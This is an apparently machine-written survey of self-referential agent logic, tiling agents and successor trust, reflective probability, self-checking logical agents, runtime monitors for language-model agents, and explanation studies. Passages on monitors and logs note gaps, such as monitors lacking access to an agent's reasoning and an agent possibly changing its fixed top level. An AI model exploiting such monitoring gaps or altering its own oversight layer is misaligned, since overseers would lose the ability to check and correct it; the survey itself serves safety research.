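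A person may likewise have excellent reasons to think the robot is consistent. But a proof of its consistency has to use assumptions the robot lacks, and someone who doubts the robot's axioms will probably doubt those assumptions too.

### The knower paradox

So a consistent reasoner cannot in general prove the truth principle for provability, which says that if it can prove a sentence, that sentence is true. David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed in 1960 that the same principle for knowledge can lead to a contradiction when an agent can refer to its own sentences, even though the principle seems harmless because nobody can know something false.

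Let S be the sentence "The household robot does not know S." If the robot knew S, S would be true, so the robot would not know it. Therefore the robot does not know S. This is what S states, so we have proved S. The robot can follow the same proof and come to know S, which contradicts the proof's conclusion.

To write this down, treat knowledge as a predicate, so that Know('S') applies to the name of a sentence in the way that "is long" might:

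| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Know('S') → S | truth principle |
| 2 | S ↔ ¬Know('S') | diagonalisation |
| 3 | ¬Know('S') | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | S | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | Know('S') | necessitation, from line 4 |

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. The argument needs only the truth principle and necessitation, not closure or either form of introspection, so the contradiction remains even if the agent doesn't know every consequence of what it knows.

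Montague's theorem of 1963 goes further by weakening necessitation, so that the agent does not automatically know everything its designer can prove about it. Bolander gives simplified proofs of this and several related results, all based on a sentence like S. In each case the theory also contains basic arithmetic, and the assumptions in the right-hand column lead to a contradiction:

| Result | Assumptions about the agent |
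|---|---|
| Tarski | It knows exactly the true sentences. |
| Montague, 1963 | It knows only truths and knows this about itself. It also knows basic arithmetic, and its knowledge is closed under implication. |
| Thomason, 1980 | It believes that its beliefs are true, never believes both a sentence and its negation, and has positive introspection. It also believes basic arithmetic, and its beliefs are closed under implication. |
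| Bolander, 2003 | It never believes both a sentence and its negation, and has positive and negative introspection. It also believes basic arithmetic, and its beliefs are closed under implication. |

The last result is the most worrying for self-aware agents because it does not depend on their beliefs being true. Let β be equivalent to "I do not believe β". If the agent believes β, then by closure it believes that it does not believe β, and by positive introspection it believes that it does. Since it never believes both a sentence and its negation, it does not believe β. By negative introspection it believes that it does not, and by closure it then believes β, a contradiction. The owner's remark about the visitor, "If you do not believe that one is coming, one is coming," put the autoepistemic agent in the same loop, but there the owner had to supply the sentence, while here the agent's own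 language already contains it.

Never giving the robot a sentence as odd as S is not enough to avoid trouble, as an example from Bolander shows. A robot that has never heard of the striped block should be able to know φ, "I know nothing about the striped block," so that it can ask where the block is. But if "about" covers every sentence that mentions a thing, φ is itself about the striped block. Knowing φ would then make φ false, which is a contradiction, because anything the robot knows must be true.

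### Why the operator K escapes

S5 has both the truth principle and necessitation, and it is consistent. A model with a single possible world proves this. In this model, Kφ is true exactly when φ is true, so every principle of S5 holds, and principles that all hold in one model cannot imply a contradiction. A sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence" would be equivalent to its own negation in this model, so S5 has no such sentence. DLEK and L-DINF also have models, and their operators attach directly to sentences, so the paradox cannot arise in them either.

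These logics avoid contradictions because they have no names for their own sentences. Bolander notes that an operator leads to the same contradictions once a designer adds enough machinery to encode sentences and substitute names into them.

The drawback is that an agent cannot generalise over beliefs. In one of Bolander's examples, an agent called Ole sends two others, Bill and Sue, to gather information about cool jazz on the internet. When they report back, he works out that Bill has been everywhere Sue has been. He should conclude that Bill knows everything Sue knows about it, question only Bill, and send Sue on another errand. With an operator for each agent, Ole can state that Bill knows a particular fact if Sue does, but he cannot state that this holds for all facts. L-DINF's care robots have the same limitation. Anne can have background knowledge that she can infer a given sentence,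 but the language cannot express "Anne can infer everything that Bob can".

In S5 an agent knows every instance of Kφ → φ. This is compatible with Löb's theorem as long as K describes what the agent's information rules out. But if a designer builds a theorem prover that includes arithmetic and reads Kφ as "the prover can derive φ", S5 is false of the prover, because by Löb's theorem a consistent prover of this kind cannot derive every instance of Kφ → φ.

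Ahrenbach thinks that using an operator does not adequately avoid the problem. People understand sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2", so on his view a logic for human-like agents must contain them, and adding them makes both S5 and the usual logic of belief inconsistent. He is right about this. His suggestion that logicians already admit such sentences when they define common knowledge of φ as "φ, and everyone knows that this is common knowledge" is weaker, since the usual logics of common knowledge have models. Löb's sentence L causes inconsistency because it appears in the "if" part of its own definition, whereas the definition of common knowledge has no "if" part.

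### Three ways out

One way to avoid the contradiction is to divide the language into levels. The predicate Know₀ applies only to sentences about the world, Know₁ applies also to sentences containing Know₀, and so on. The sentence "the robot does not know₀ this sentence" contains Know₀, so Know₀ does not apply to it. The sentence is therefore true, and the robot can know₁ it without contradiction.

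The drawback is that no level covers everything. "Some of my beliefs are false" has to mean "some of my beliefs below level 5 are false", so the robot cannot include the belief it is expressing. Agents who think about each other run into worse problems. If Anne believes that everything Bob believes about her is wrong, and Bob believes the same of her beliefs about him, each belief needs a higher level than the other, which is impossible.

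Another approach keeps a single predicate but restricts the principles. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proved in 1988 that Montague's and Thomason's assumptions are consistent if a designer applies them only to "regular" sentences, in which the knowledge predicate applies to the names of particular regular sentences and never to a variable. Bolander objects that this restriction loses the advantage of using a predicate. The robot can still write "Bill knows everything Sue knows", but it cannot apply the principles to that sentence, and for regular sentences an operator would work just as well. He considers a later extension by Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus an almost trivial consequence of the 1988 theorem as they state it.

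Bolander's own method is to identify the sentences that cause the trouble. He draws a graph with an arrow from each sentence to the sentences it refers to, to its parts, and, if it is a general statement, to its instances. A sentence is self-referential if some path of arrows leads back to it. He keeps the dangerous cycles out of the principles and so obtains consistent theories that cover considerably more than the regular sentences. This is the most useful of the three approaches for an introspective robot, but the designer has to narrow any statement about all of the robot's beliefs. Such a statement has an instance about itself, so on the simplest version of the test even "some of my beliefs are false" is self-referential. For the striped block, Bolander narrows the statement by redefining "about".

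Provability logic gives up the truth principle itself. It keeps closure and necessitation and adds Löb's theorem as an axiom:

□(□P → P) → □P

Positive introspection then follows. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that this logic captures exactly the general principles that standard arithmetic can prove about its own proofs. A program can decide whether any given formula is a theorem of the logic. If an agent's beliefs come from a theorem prover, this logic accurately describes its self-knowledge. However, □P no longer guarantees P, so the logic does not describe knowledge, and Ahrenbach is unwilling to accept this without a much fuller philosophical defence. He proposes two combined logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the problem in other ways.

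### Trusting a successor

An agent that never changed could perhaps do without a proof of its own reliability. But a real agent is a physical part of the world and may be able to alter or replace itself. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action instead place the agent outside its environment, with no need to reason about itself.

Suppose the household robot acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and the manufacturer offers it a faster controller with the same axioms and the same rule. The robot cannot check the new controller's actions one by one, because it does not know what situations will come up. It would have to argue in general terms:

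1. The new controller will act only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever the new controller proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever it does will be safe.

The second step is □P → P for every claim P about safety. By Löb's theorem, a consistent robot can prove □P → P only when it can already prove P. It can therefore endorse only those of its successor's conclusions that it could prove itself.

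*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls this the Löbian obstacle. A "tiling" agent would approve the construction of an agent very like itself, which would approve another, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The robot could approve a successor with weaker axioms. If it assumes arithmetic plus the statement that whatever arithmetic proves is true, it can trust a controller that uses arithmetic alone. But that controller can approve only something weaker still, so the agents lose a little mathematical strength with each generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but regarded them as only a partial answer.

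The robot faces the same difficulty even without new hardware if it has to decide in the morning whether to rely on what it will prove at noon.

Designers may not need to solve this problem. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about the tiling research, would prefer to assume that the learning algorithm has a fixed top level, which the AI cannot change however capable it becomes below that level. People could then use stronger assumptions to argue from outside the system that this level is safe. This seems sensible for a household robot, which has no reason to redesign its own theorem prover. It helps less if people want the agent to design better agents, or if the agent finds a way to change the fixed level anyway.

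### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

The proof of Löb's theorem depends on each sentence being either proved or not proved. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász asked what happens if an agent assigns probabilities to sentences instead. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a page from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announces their finding that a language can contain a symbol for its own probability function, even though it cannot contain its own truth predicate.

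Let P(φ) now be the probability the agent gives to φ, and P('φ') the agent's own term for that number. Their reflection principle applies to all sentences φ and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

An agent that gives rain a probability of 0.7 is therefore certain that its probability for rain lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and between any closer bounds on either side of 0.7. But the principle does not require the agent to be certain that its probability is exactly 0.7.

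That small gap defeats the liar. Let G be equivalent to "my probability for G is below one half":

- If P(G) were 0.3, the agent would be certain that its probability was below one half, and so certain of G. P(G) would have to be 1.
- If P(G) were 0.7, it would be certain that its probability was above one half, and so certain that G was false. P(G) would have to be 0.
- If P(G) is exactly 0.5, the agent is certain that its probability lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and within every narrower margin around one half. It can still be undecided about whether the number is slightly below one half, and giving that a probability of 0.5 is consistent.

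The theorem guarantees that some coherent assignment of probabilities satisfies the principle for every sentence at once, but it does not show how to compute one, as *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges. The principle also does not make the probabilities accurate, so an agent could know its own probabilities to a thousand decimal places and still be wrong about every shutter and seedling in the house.

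According to a later paper, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, an agent that satisfies the principle must assign probability zero to the combined statement that its probabilities are coherent and satisfy a version of the principle. This is a harsh relative of Gödel's second theorem, since the agent cannot consider the statement even slightly likely.

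*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that such an agent must also give probability zero to the ordinary natural numbers being the only numbers. Sentence G gives an idea of why. If the agent's probability for G is below one half but above 0.49, 0.499 and every other such bound, it differs from one half by less than any ordinary positive fraction, which cannot happen with ordinary numbers.

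In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, the philosopher Catrin Campbell-Moore keeps the introspection principle but states it with a truth predicate. For example, if it is true that the agent's probability for φ is at least 0.7, the agent is certain of this. Her principles are consistent, but some self-referential sentences receive only a range of probabilities, and an agent would need a further rule to bet on them.

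### Trusting what one will believe later

The reflection principle concerns an agent's present opinions, but a robot that relies on its noon self needs to trust its future ones. The best-known result about this kind of trust is in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016), which constructs an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and keeps revising them as it computes.

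The logical induction algorithm works like a betting market. Each sentence has a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability. A theorem prover gradually proves more sentences, and a bet on a proved sentence is worth 1. The traders are all the betting strategies that a reasonably fast program could follow. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains why this standard suits a reasoner with limited computing power. The usual standard requires that nobody can ever construct a set of bets that is certain to take the agent's money. Because somebody who has worked out more consequences than the agent can always construct such bets, a logical inductor only has to be hard to exploit.

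Its self-trust property is roughly this:

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p, approximately

Suppose the robot is estimating the probability that a complicated program will ever stop. On the assumption that its estimate will be above 90 per cent after another year of computing, its estimate now should already be about 90 per cent or more. If it kept pricing such bets at 60, a trader could buy them, sell when the price rose to 90, and repeat this with other sentences while the mispricing lasted. The algorithm's standard rules out such profits, so the mispricing has to disappear.

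This is the sort of trust the robot wanted in its noon self, and Löb's theorem allows it, because the robot never becomes certain that its later conclusions are true. Similarly, if the inductor's axioms are consistent, it eventually becomes confident that no contradiction has a proof below a given length, even if that length grows very rapidly. But the probability it assigns to the full statement that they are consistent settles strictly between 0 and 1.

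The guarantee holds only in the long run, which could begin on day 10 or day 10 billion. Until then, as Demski and colleagues remark, a logical inductor's beliefs can be almost anything. The algorithm is also far too slow to run on any sizable problem. Finally, the guarantee covers only the same algorithm's later opinions about mathematical sentences. It does not extend to a redesigned successor or to how either system will act.

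### Trusting what one will do later

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of action, without mentioning proof. One agent trusts another, or its own later self, if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They then look for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility trusts itself.

Suppose the robot can wire the shutter in the morning so that it will close at noon whatever happens. Otherwise it will decide at noon. Their main argument compares the two options:

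1. Wiring the shutter is worth exactly as much as leaving the wires alone and closing the shutter at noon by choice, because only the robot's outward behaviour matters.
2. That is worth no more than the best possible combination of a morning action and a noon action.
3. The robot expects that letting its noon self choose will be worth at least as much as the best combination.
4. It knows that its noon self will choose by the same decision rule. The robot therefore has no reason to prefer the wiring.

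The robot only needs to know the rule by which its noon self will decide, without predicting what that self will do. This satisfies what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust another agent whose specific actions it cannot predict.

The argument depends heavily on its assumptions, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge. For the third step, the robot has to know how valuable its best noon action will be before it knows what that action is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The argument also involves expectations about the agent's own expectations, which they do not fully formalise. The modifications it considers are also narrow, since each can force only one later action.

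A further assumption excludes cases in which the agent fails to coordinate its own decisions. Suppose somebody asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory of the first choice in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each. If the agent expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one too. It would then have a good reason to rewire itself to press green, and it would be right not to trust itself.

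A later working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, relaxes the third step. If the robot underestimates the value of its noon choice by at most some amount, wiring the shutter can look better than leaving it alone by at most that same amount. A learning agent could therefore come to trust itself almost completely, provided its estimates improve for all the later decisions it could override, not only those it has practised.

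## Agents that check their own behaviour while running

An agent that cannot prove that all its future conclusions will be true can still test its behaviour while it runs. In *Self-checking Logical Agents* (2013), Stefania Costantini, one of L-DINF's designers, proposed giving a logical agent a second layer of rules about its own goals, actions and beliefs. The agent tests these rules at set intervals and starts a repair when one fails.

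### Why certification is not enough

Developers often have to verify that an autonomous system meets a regulator's requirements before it goes into service in a field such as aviation or healthcare. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, describes this verification as part of certification. Developers can test the system in sample scenarios, prove theorems about a logical description of it, or use model checking, in which a program searches every state the system can reach for one that breaks a requirement.

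All three methods examine the agent before deployment. In *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, Costantini (2024) objects that agents change afterwards. If the household robot learns a new rule in July, its certificate from June doesn't cover the program it now runs. Citing Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, Costantini also warns that learning may give an agent goals its designer never intended.

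The abstract of an earlier version, Costantini's *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behavior in intelligent logical agents* (2020), mentions only agents that change in this way. The 2024 paper adds systems that agents can join or leave at any time. For example, if a neighbour's delivery robot connects to the house's network, nobody has verified the two robots together.

Costantini also makes a weaker argument, about an agent that supplies and consumes a limited resource, such as water, and must never let it run low. Since these actions can occur in any order and any number of times, Costantini concludes that verification in advance is hardly applicable. But suppose the agent may take water only if at least 10 litres would remain. Supplying water only raises the level, so if the tank starts with more than 10 litres, no sequence of these actions can take it below 10. A theorem prover can establish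 this before deployment, however many sequences there are.

That proof assumes that the tank has no leak and that the agent never learns a way around the restriction. Self-checking is most useful where such assumptions may fail. Costantini presents it as a supplement to advance verification, not a replacement.

### A logic of time intervals

Costantini's rules use A-ILTL, or Agent-Oriented Interval Linear Temporal Logic. It extends a standard logic of time, whose operators mean "always", "eventually" and "never", by adding a start m and an end n:

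| Operator | Written in a program | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| G | ALWAYS(m, n) φ | φ is true in every state from m to n |
| F | EVENTUALLY(m, n) φ | φ is true in at least one state from m to n |
| N | NEVER(m, n) φ | φ is true in no state from m to n |
| E | SOMETIMES(m, n; k) φ | φ is true repeatedly between m and n, at intervals of k |

A state here is a stage in the agent's operation. It includes the agent's program at that stage and a timestamped history of what the agent has perceived and done.

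One published rule keeps an office at a comfortable temperature:

ALWAYS(8:00, 17:00; 10 min) 19 ≤ temperature ≤ 21 ÷ modify_temperature(S)

The agent checks the temperature every ten minutes during office hours. If the condition before the ÷ sign fails, the agent carries out the repair after the sign. In this example, the repair is to heat or cool the office using S, the cheapest available energy source.

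How often the agent checks a rule affects what the rule requires as well as how much work checking takes. Formally, a rule with a checking interval applies only to the states the agent checks. If the office reaches 24 degrees at 9:03 and is back at 21 by 9:10, all between checks, the agent has not violated the rule. Costantini therefore recommends much more frequent checks for a critical appliance than for domestic heating.

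The rules can also refer to the agent's own goals and plans. One rule makes the agent retry an unachieved goal if the goal is still possible and its time has not run out. *Towards Humanized Ethical Intelligent Agents*, by Costantini, Dyoub and Pitoni, includes a more drastic rule for goals such as getting an ambulance to a patient. If time has run out but the goal is still possible, the agent replaces its planning module and tries again. This resembles the metacognitive loop, but the agent monitors only what its designer considers relevant.

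Periodic checks may come too late to prevent a harmful action, so Costantini and colleagues add a check before each action. The agent looks for rules that permit or forbid the action in the present context. For instance, shooting an opponent may be acceptable in a video game but not on the street. The action goes ahead only if any permission rule for it succeeds and no prohibition does. L-DINF's 2026 trust thresholds serve a similar purpose.

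### A cash machine that refills itself

Some checks make sense only after a particular event. For these, Costantini designed evolutionary expressions, which combine a condition with a pattern of past and future events. The most complete published example comes from the long version of the paper on self-checking, written in 2012 and reissued as Costantini's *Self-checking Logical Agents* (2021). An agent manages a bank's cash machine and expects each filling to last eight hours. The rule has seven parts:

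| Part | Text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Past event | fill_machine_P(Q) : T | The agent put the amount Q into the machine at time T. |
| Condition | ALWAYS(T, T1) (machine_content(B), B > minimum) | The balance B stays above a minimum from T to T1. |
| Context | T1 = T + 8 hours | The interval lasts eight hours. |
| Expected events | withdraw(A, S)+ | Customers may make any number of withdrawals. |
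| Repair if violated | fill_machine_A(Q), reconsider_quantity(Q, Q1) | The agent refills the machine and reconsiders the standard amount. |
| Breaking event | robbery | After a robbery, the condition no longer applies. |
| Repair if broken | call_police_A | The agent calls the police. |

The endings P and A mark past events and actions. Suppose that the standard amount is €20,000, the minimum is €1,000, and the agent checks every ten minutes:

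1. At 8:00 the agent fills the machine and records the action. The rule now applies until 16:00.
2. Customers withdraw money, and the agent lowers its record of the balance each time. The rule expects withdrawals, so it stays in force.
3. At 13:50 the balance is €1,400 and the machine passes the check. At 14:00 the balance is €900, so the condition fails.
4. The agent finds no robbery in its history and treats the failure as a violation. It adds €20,000 and perhaps raises the standard amount to €25,000.
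5. The refill is a new past event, so a new eight-hour interval begins at 14:00.

The agent thus corrects both the shortage and the estimate that led to it. In the minutes between checks, another rule requires the agent to compare the balance with the sum requested before paying out, and to show an error message if there is too little money.

The published definitions differ on whether a failed robbery breaks the rule. In the long version, a robbery breaks the rule only if the balance is also too low, so the agent would not call the police if the thieves left empty-handed. In the 2013 and 2024 papers, a robbery alone breaks the rule, which is better for a bank.

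### Verifying an agent's decisions in advance

Dennis and Fisher (2020), in *Verifiable Self-Aware Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, build agent-based systems from separate modules to make them easier to verify. One module, a "rational agent", makes the key decisions and represents its intentions explicitly. They consider self-awareness from this agent's standpoint. Because the intentions are explicit, a verification tool can examine why the system chooses an action as well as what it does.

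*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes tools for this approach. Designers write the rational agent in the Gwendolen language, and the AJPF model checker explores what the program can do. AJPF can check statements about the agent's mental state, for example that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location.

AJPF also addresses one of Costantini's complaints about model checking. Designers often had to rewrite an agent in another language before they could check it, with no guarantee that the two versions matched. AJPF checks the code that the agent will run, and it does this before the agent starts, so it does not slow the agent down.

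A designer might check that the household robot never intends to close the shutter while believing that this would harm the seedlings. If the check succeeds, the robot will never knowingly harm them. But the seedlings could still wilt if the robot fails to infer from its premises that closing the shutter would harm them.

The two methods differ in what they can establish:

| Method | Before deployment | During operation |
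|---|---|---|
| Model checking the rational agent | Every run of the program has the required property, if the assumptions about its surroundings are correct. | The check adds no delay, but gives no warning if the program or its surroundings change. |
| Self-checking with A-ILTL | The rules alone establish nothing about how the agent will behave. | The agent can detect violations in its present run and attempt a repair. |

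The methods would work well together if a designer verified the fixed part of the program and used run-time checks to test the proof's assumptions. For example, the proof might assume that the shutter opens within a minute of a command, and the robot could check this after each command. Costantini leaves to future work the question of which properties need run-time checks.

### Rules that do the opposite of what they should

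An agent checks only what its designer wrote down. The household robot will check on the seedlings only if a rule mentions them or some wider category that includes them. Costantini acknowledges that the designer chooses which properties to check, and cites a remark by the verification researcher Kristin Rozier that writing specifications is the biggest obstacle to run-time verification.

The published rules themselves show how easily a designer can go wrong. In the 2024 paper, Costantini includes a rule that should make an agent drop any goal that its designer did not specify or its user did not approve:

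ALWAYS (goal(G), not designer_specified(G) OR not user_approved(G)) ÷ drop(G)

The repair starts when the condition fails. The condition requires G always to be an unapproved goal, so the agent would keep unapproved goals and drop approved ones. Replacing ALWAYS with NEVER would correct the rule. A rule for recharging a robot every six hours contains the same mistake, so the robot would recharge when it had recently done so.

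Costantini, Dyoub and Pitoni borrow an example from the logician Marek Sergot in which Romeo and Juliet are too young to marry under Swiss law without their parents' consent. Married people count as adults, so the two could each marry someone else, kill that spouse, and then marry each other. A self-checking rule is meant to stop the agent from following such a plan. The rule correctly forbids the agent from having a plan that contains an unethical action, but the repair printed in the paper is execute_plan(P), so an agent that detected the murderous plan would carry it out.

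These are probably slips that a short test would reveal. But they mean a designer should verify the checking rules as well as the agent, and can do so before deployment if the rules are fixed.

Costantini's goal rule, once corrected, partly answers the objection about coverage. It lists what the agent may pursue instead of what it may not, so it also catches bad goals that nobody foresaw. However, someone still has to approve the right goals. Costantini also suggests that agents could learn ethical rules from human-labelled examples. But agents need self-checking partly because learning is unpredictable, and learned checks would be unpredictable too.

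A more systematic reply comes from work on social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) uses an assistive robot, ALMI, as its example. One of ALMI's rules concerns respect for the user's autonomy when the robot contacts emergency support.

Software tools then check whether the rules are well formed. If a rule requires something the robot cannot do, the designers change the robot's capabilities. If they cannot find a stable combination of rules and capabilities, they should stop the project. This process would probably catch more errors than a programmer writing rules alone, but it cannot guarantee that the designers thought of the seedlings. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) belongs to the same line of research.

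### What the checks cost

Costantini estimates that the time for one round of checks grows in proportion to the number of rules. If a robot has 20 rules and each takes 5 milliseconds to check, a round takes a tenth of a second. Running a round every ten seconds would use 1 per cent of the robot's time, and running one every second would use 10 per cent. Costantini advises designers to keep the number of rules low and to set their frequencies carefully.

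The estimate takes the time for the slowest rule as given, but that time can be long. To apply the rule about retrying a goal, the agent has to establish that the goal is still possible, and Costantini uses a separate logic program and solver for this. A few such rules could take longer than hundreds of temperature checks.

Costantini's main experiment used DALI, an agent programming language that extends the logic programming language Prolog. An agent put up to 500 random numbers in a queue and then removed them, under the rule that the queue must never contain the same number twice. Costantini compared a DALI program with one in ordinary Prolog. Prolog was slightly faster for short queues, and DALI was faster for longer ones. Costantini concludes that the overhead of self-checking is acceptable.

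The experiment does not support that conclusion. The printed DALI program contains no A-ILTL rule and instead searches its record of past actions for each new number before adding it. Costantini also left out the frequency of checks, so the experiment did not measure the overhead of repeated self-checking.

The comparison with Prolog is also doubtful. Both programs draw from about 300 numbers, so the first repeat should come after about 22 draws on average. The Prolog program continues after a repeat, but the DALI program as printed has no instructions for doing so and would stop adding numbers. If Costantini tested the printed version, DALI may have been faster on longer queues only because it did less work.

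Costantini also reports encouraging experiments with energy management in smart buildings, but gives no figures. The rules for dropping goals, replacing a planner and avoiding unethical plans are illustrations, with no measurements of how well they work.

### Relying on the agent's own record

A self-checking agent tests its history, which contains only what it has perceived and recorded. If the cash machine's agent fails to notice a robbery, it finds the machine empty but no breaking event in its history. It then treats the shortage as an ordinary violation and refills the machine, even though the robbers may still be there.

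A record can also be accurate but not detailed enough. Another of the cash machine's rules is to alert an operator if a customer enters the room and does not leave within five minutes. The record doesn't identify the customers, and by default the agent uses the latest entry and the latest exit. Suppose one customer enters at 10:00 and collapses, and another enters at 10:03 and leaves at 10:04. The latest entry now has a matching exit, so the agent does not alert the operator.

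Costantini acknowledges that an agent treats an event as occurring at the time the agent perceives it, which may not be when it happened. According to the paper, either a reliable third party can record the time of each event, or the agent must rely on its own experience.

Recent systems for language-model agents take the first option further by moving the check outside the agent. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a separate monitor reads a log that the system can add to but that nobody can alter without leaving traces. After each event, the monitor tests every safety property. If it finds a violation, it pauses the agent, undoes the action or alerts a person. The paper describes the log as complete and trustworthy, but protection against tampering does not ensure that the entries were correct when they were made. If the robbery sensor fails to detect a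 robbery, the log will not record it.

An outside monitor is less likely to share the agent's faults, but it may have less access to the agent's reasoning. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) connects several kinds of monitor to the same agent but explicitly offers no method for verifying the model's reasoning. Costantini's rules can refer to goals and plans because a logical agent stores them as sentences.

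There is some evidence that outside monitors apply their rules correctly. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) tested a monitor on 18 records of simulated medical evacuations. One rule required clearance within a set period before a launch. The monitor found violations at 6 of 32 time points. The paper also reports that an independent program, MonPoly, gave the same results. This makes programming errors in the monitor less likely, but it cannot reveal a missing or wrong rule because both programs used the same rules.

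## Explaining reasoning to users: what experiments with people found

An owner may trust an agent too much or too little even if the agent checks its own behaviour and keeps an accurate record of its reasoning. Designers often expect explanations to help. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues argue in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that people will trust a robot more readily if they can inspect its reasoning. A more useful claim is that people who can see why an agent acted will trust it as much as it deserves.

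An explanation improves a user's decisions only if it is faithful, the user understands it, and that understanding leads the user to rely on the agent when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Logical agents have an advantage in giving faithful explanations. But experiments provide little evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

### More trust and better-placed trust

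*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. Someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly.

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, for example by asking people to rate a robot from 0 to 100 on a list of items. To measure whether reliance is well placed, they also need cases in which the agent is wrong. A simple measure is the gap between two percentages:

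gap = share of right advice followed − share of wrong advice followed

Suppose the household robot gives its owner ten right and ten wrong recommendations about her seedlings. Without explanations, she follows seven of the right ones and six of the wrong ones, a gap of 10 percentage points. With explanations, she follows nine of the right ones and eight of the wrong ones. She relies on the robot more, but the gap is still 10 points, so she is no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. If she followed nine of the right ones and three of the wrong ones, the gap would be 60 points.

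In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing people how confident the AI was brought a significant improvement, as did having the AI ask them questions. Textual explanations brought only a small improvement that was not statistically significant.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance. They classed the effect of the interventions, which included explanations, as positive in seven studies and negative in five, and found no explicit effect in six.

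### How an agent answers "why did you do that?"

Many explainable agents use the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Such an agent has beliefs about the world, goals it wants to achieve, and plans that apply under certain conditions. Its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing.

Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, built a prototype that records events such as selecting a plan or performing an action. To explain an action, it searches backwards for the choice of plan that led to the action, and then for the beliefs and events behind that choice. It goes further only if the user asks. In one example, a user asks why a robot lifted some rubble, and can then click on part of the answer to ask why the robot believed it was at position (5, 5).

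In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) combines a record of actions with a tree of the agent's goals and plans. In the main example, an agent wants coffee. It can get some from the kitchen with a staff card, from Ann's office if she is there, or from a shop if it has money. Ann is out, but the agent has money, and both its own card and a colleague's are available. It fetches its own card and gets coffee from the kitchen.

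If a user asks, "Why did you get your own card?", the answer has six parts:

| Part of the answer | Why the program includes it |
|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee. | This was the goal behind the action. |
| I had my own card. | The agent needed this to choose its own card. |
| A staff card was available. | Kitchen coffee requires one. |
| Ann was not in her office. | This ruled out office coffee. |
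| I prefer my own card to a colleague's. | The agent could have used the other card but did not. |
| I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee. | The agent could have gone to the shop but did not. |

If the user instead asks, "Why did you get your own card *instead of a colleague's*?", the explanation keeps only two parts, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. Winikoff calls this a contrastive explanation. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, full explanations could grow well beyond ten parts, while the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length.

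The two preferences in the table are less certain than the beliefs, because the program infers them from what the agent did. By default, Gwendolen, the agent language that Koeman and colleagues use, picks the first suitable plan in the agent's code. If the coffee agent worked this way, its explanation might list a preference for its own card only because that plan came first. In Winikoff's trees, the designer can mark options as ordered, which prevents this error if the options are marked correctly.

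Putting the answer into English can also introduce errors, even when the underlying record is accurate. Koeman and colleagues use a dictionary that gives a phrase for each logical predicate, and Winikoff worded the explanations for a user study by hand. In two of that study's scenarios, a drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full explanation described its task as guiding a first responder.

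### When an explanation is worse than none

Winikoff's study compared full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation. The 104 people included in the analysis read about three actions by a pancake-making robot and three by a search-and-rescue drone, then rated their trust in each system and judged whether it had done what it should.

Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, the median trust rating for the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none.

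In one of these scenarios, about flipping a pancake, the robot explained that the first side was ready, that it wanted to cook pancakes and to make pancakes, and that it had a spatula. Winikoff suggests that overly long or complex explanations may reduce confidence.

Shorter explanations can leave out the main reason. In the other scenario, the drone flew towards a charging station because its battery was low. The contrastive explanation was that it flew there "instead of charging the battery" because it was not at the station. This is true but omits the low battery, and participants preferred the full explanation. The program had contrasted the action with an alternative that few people would have thought of. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative themselves.

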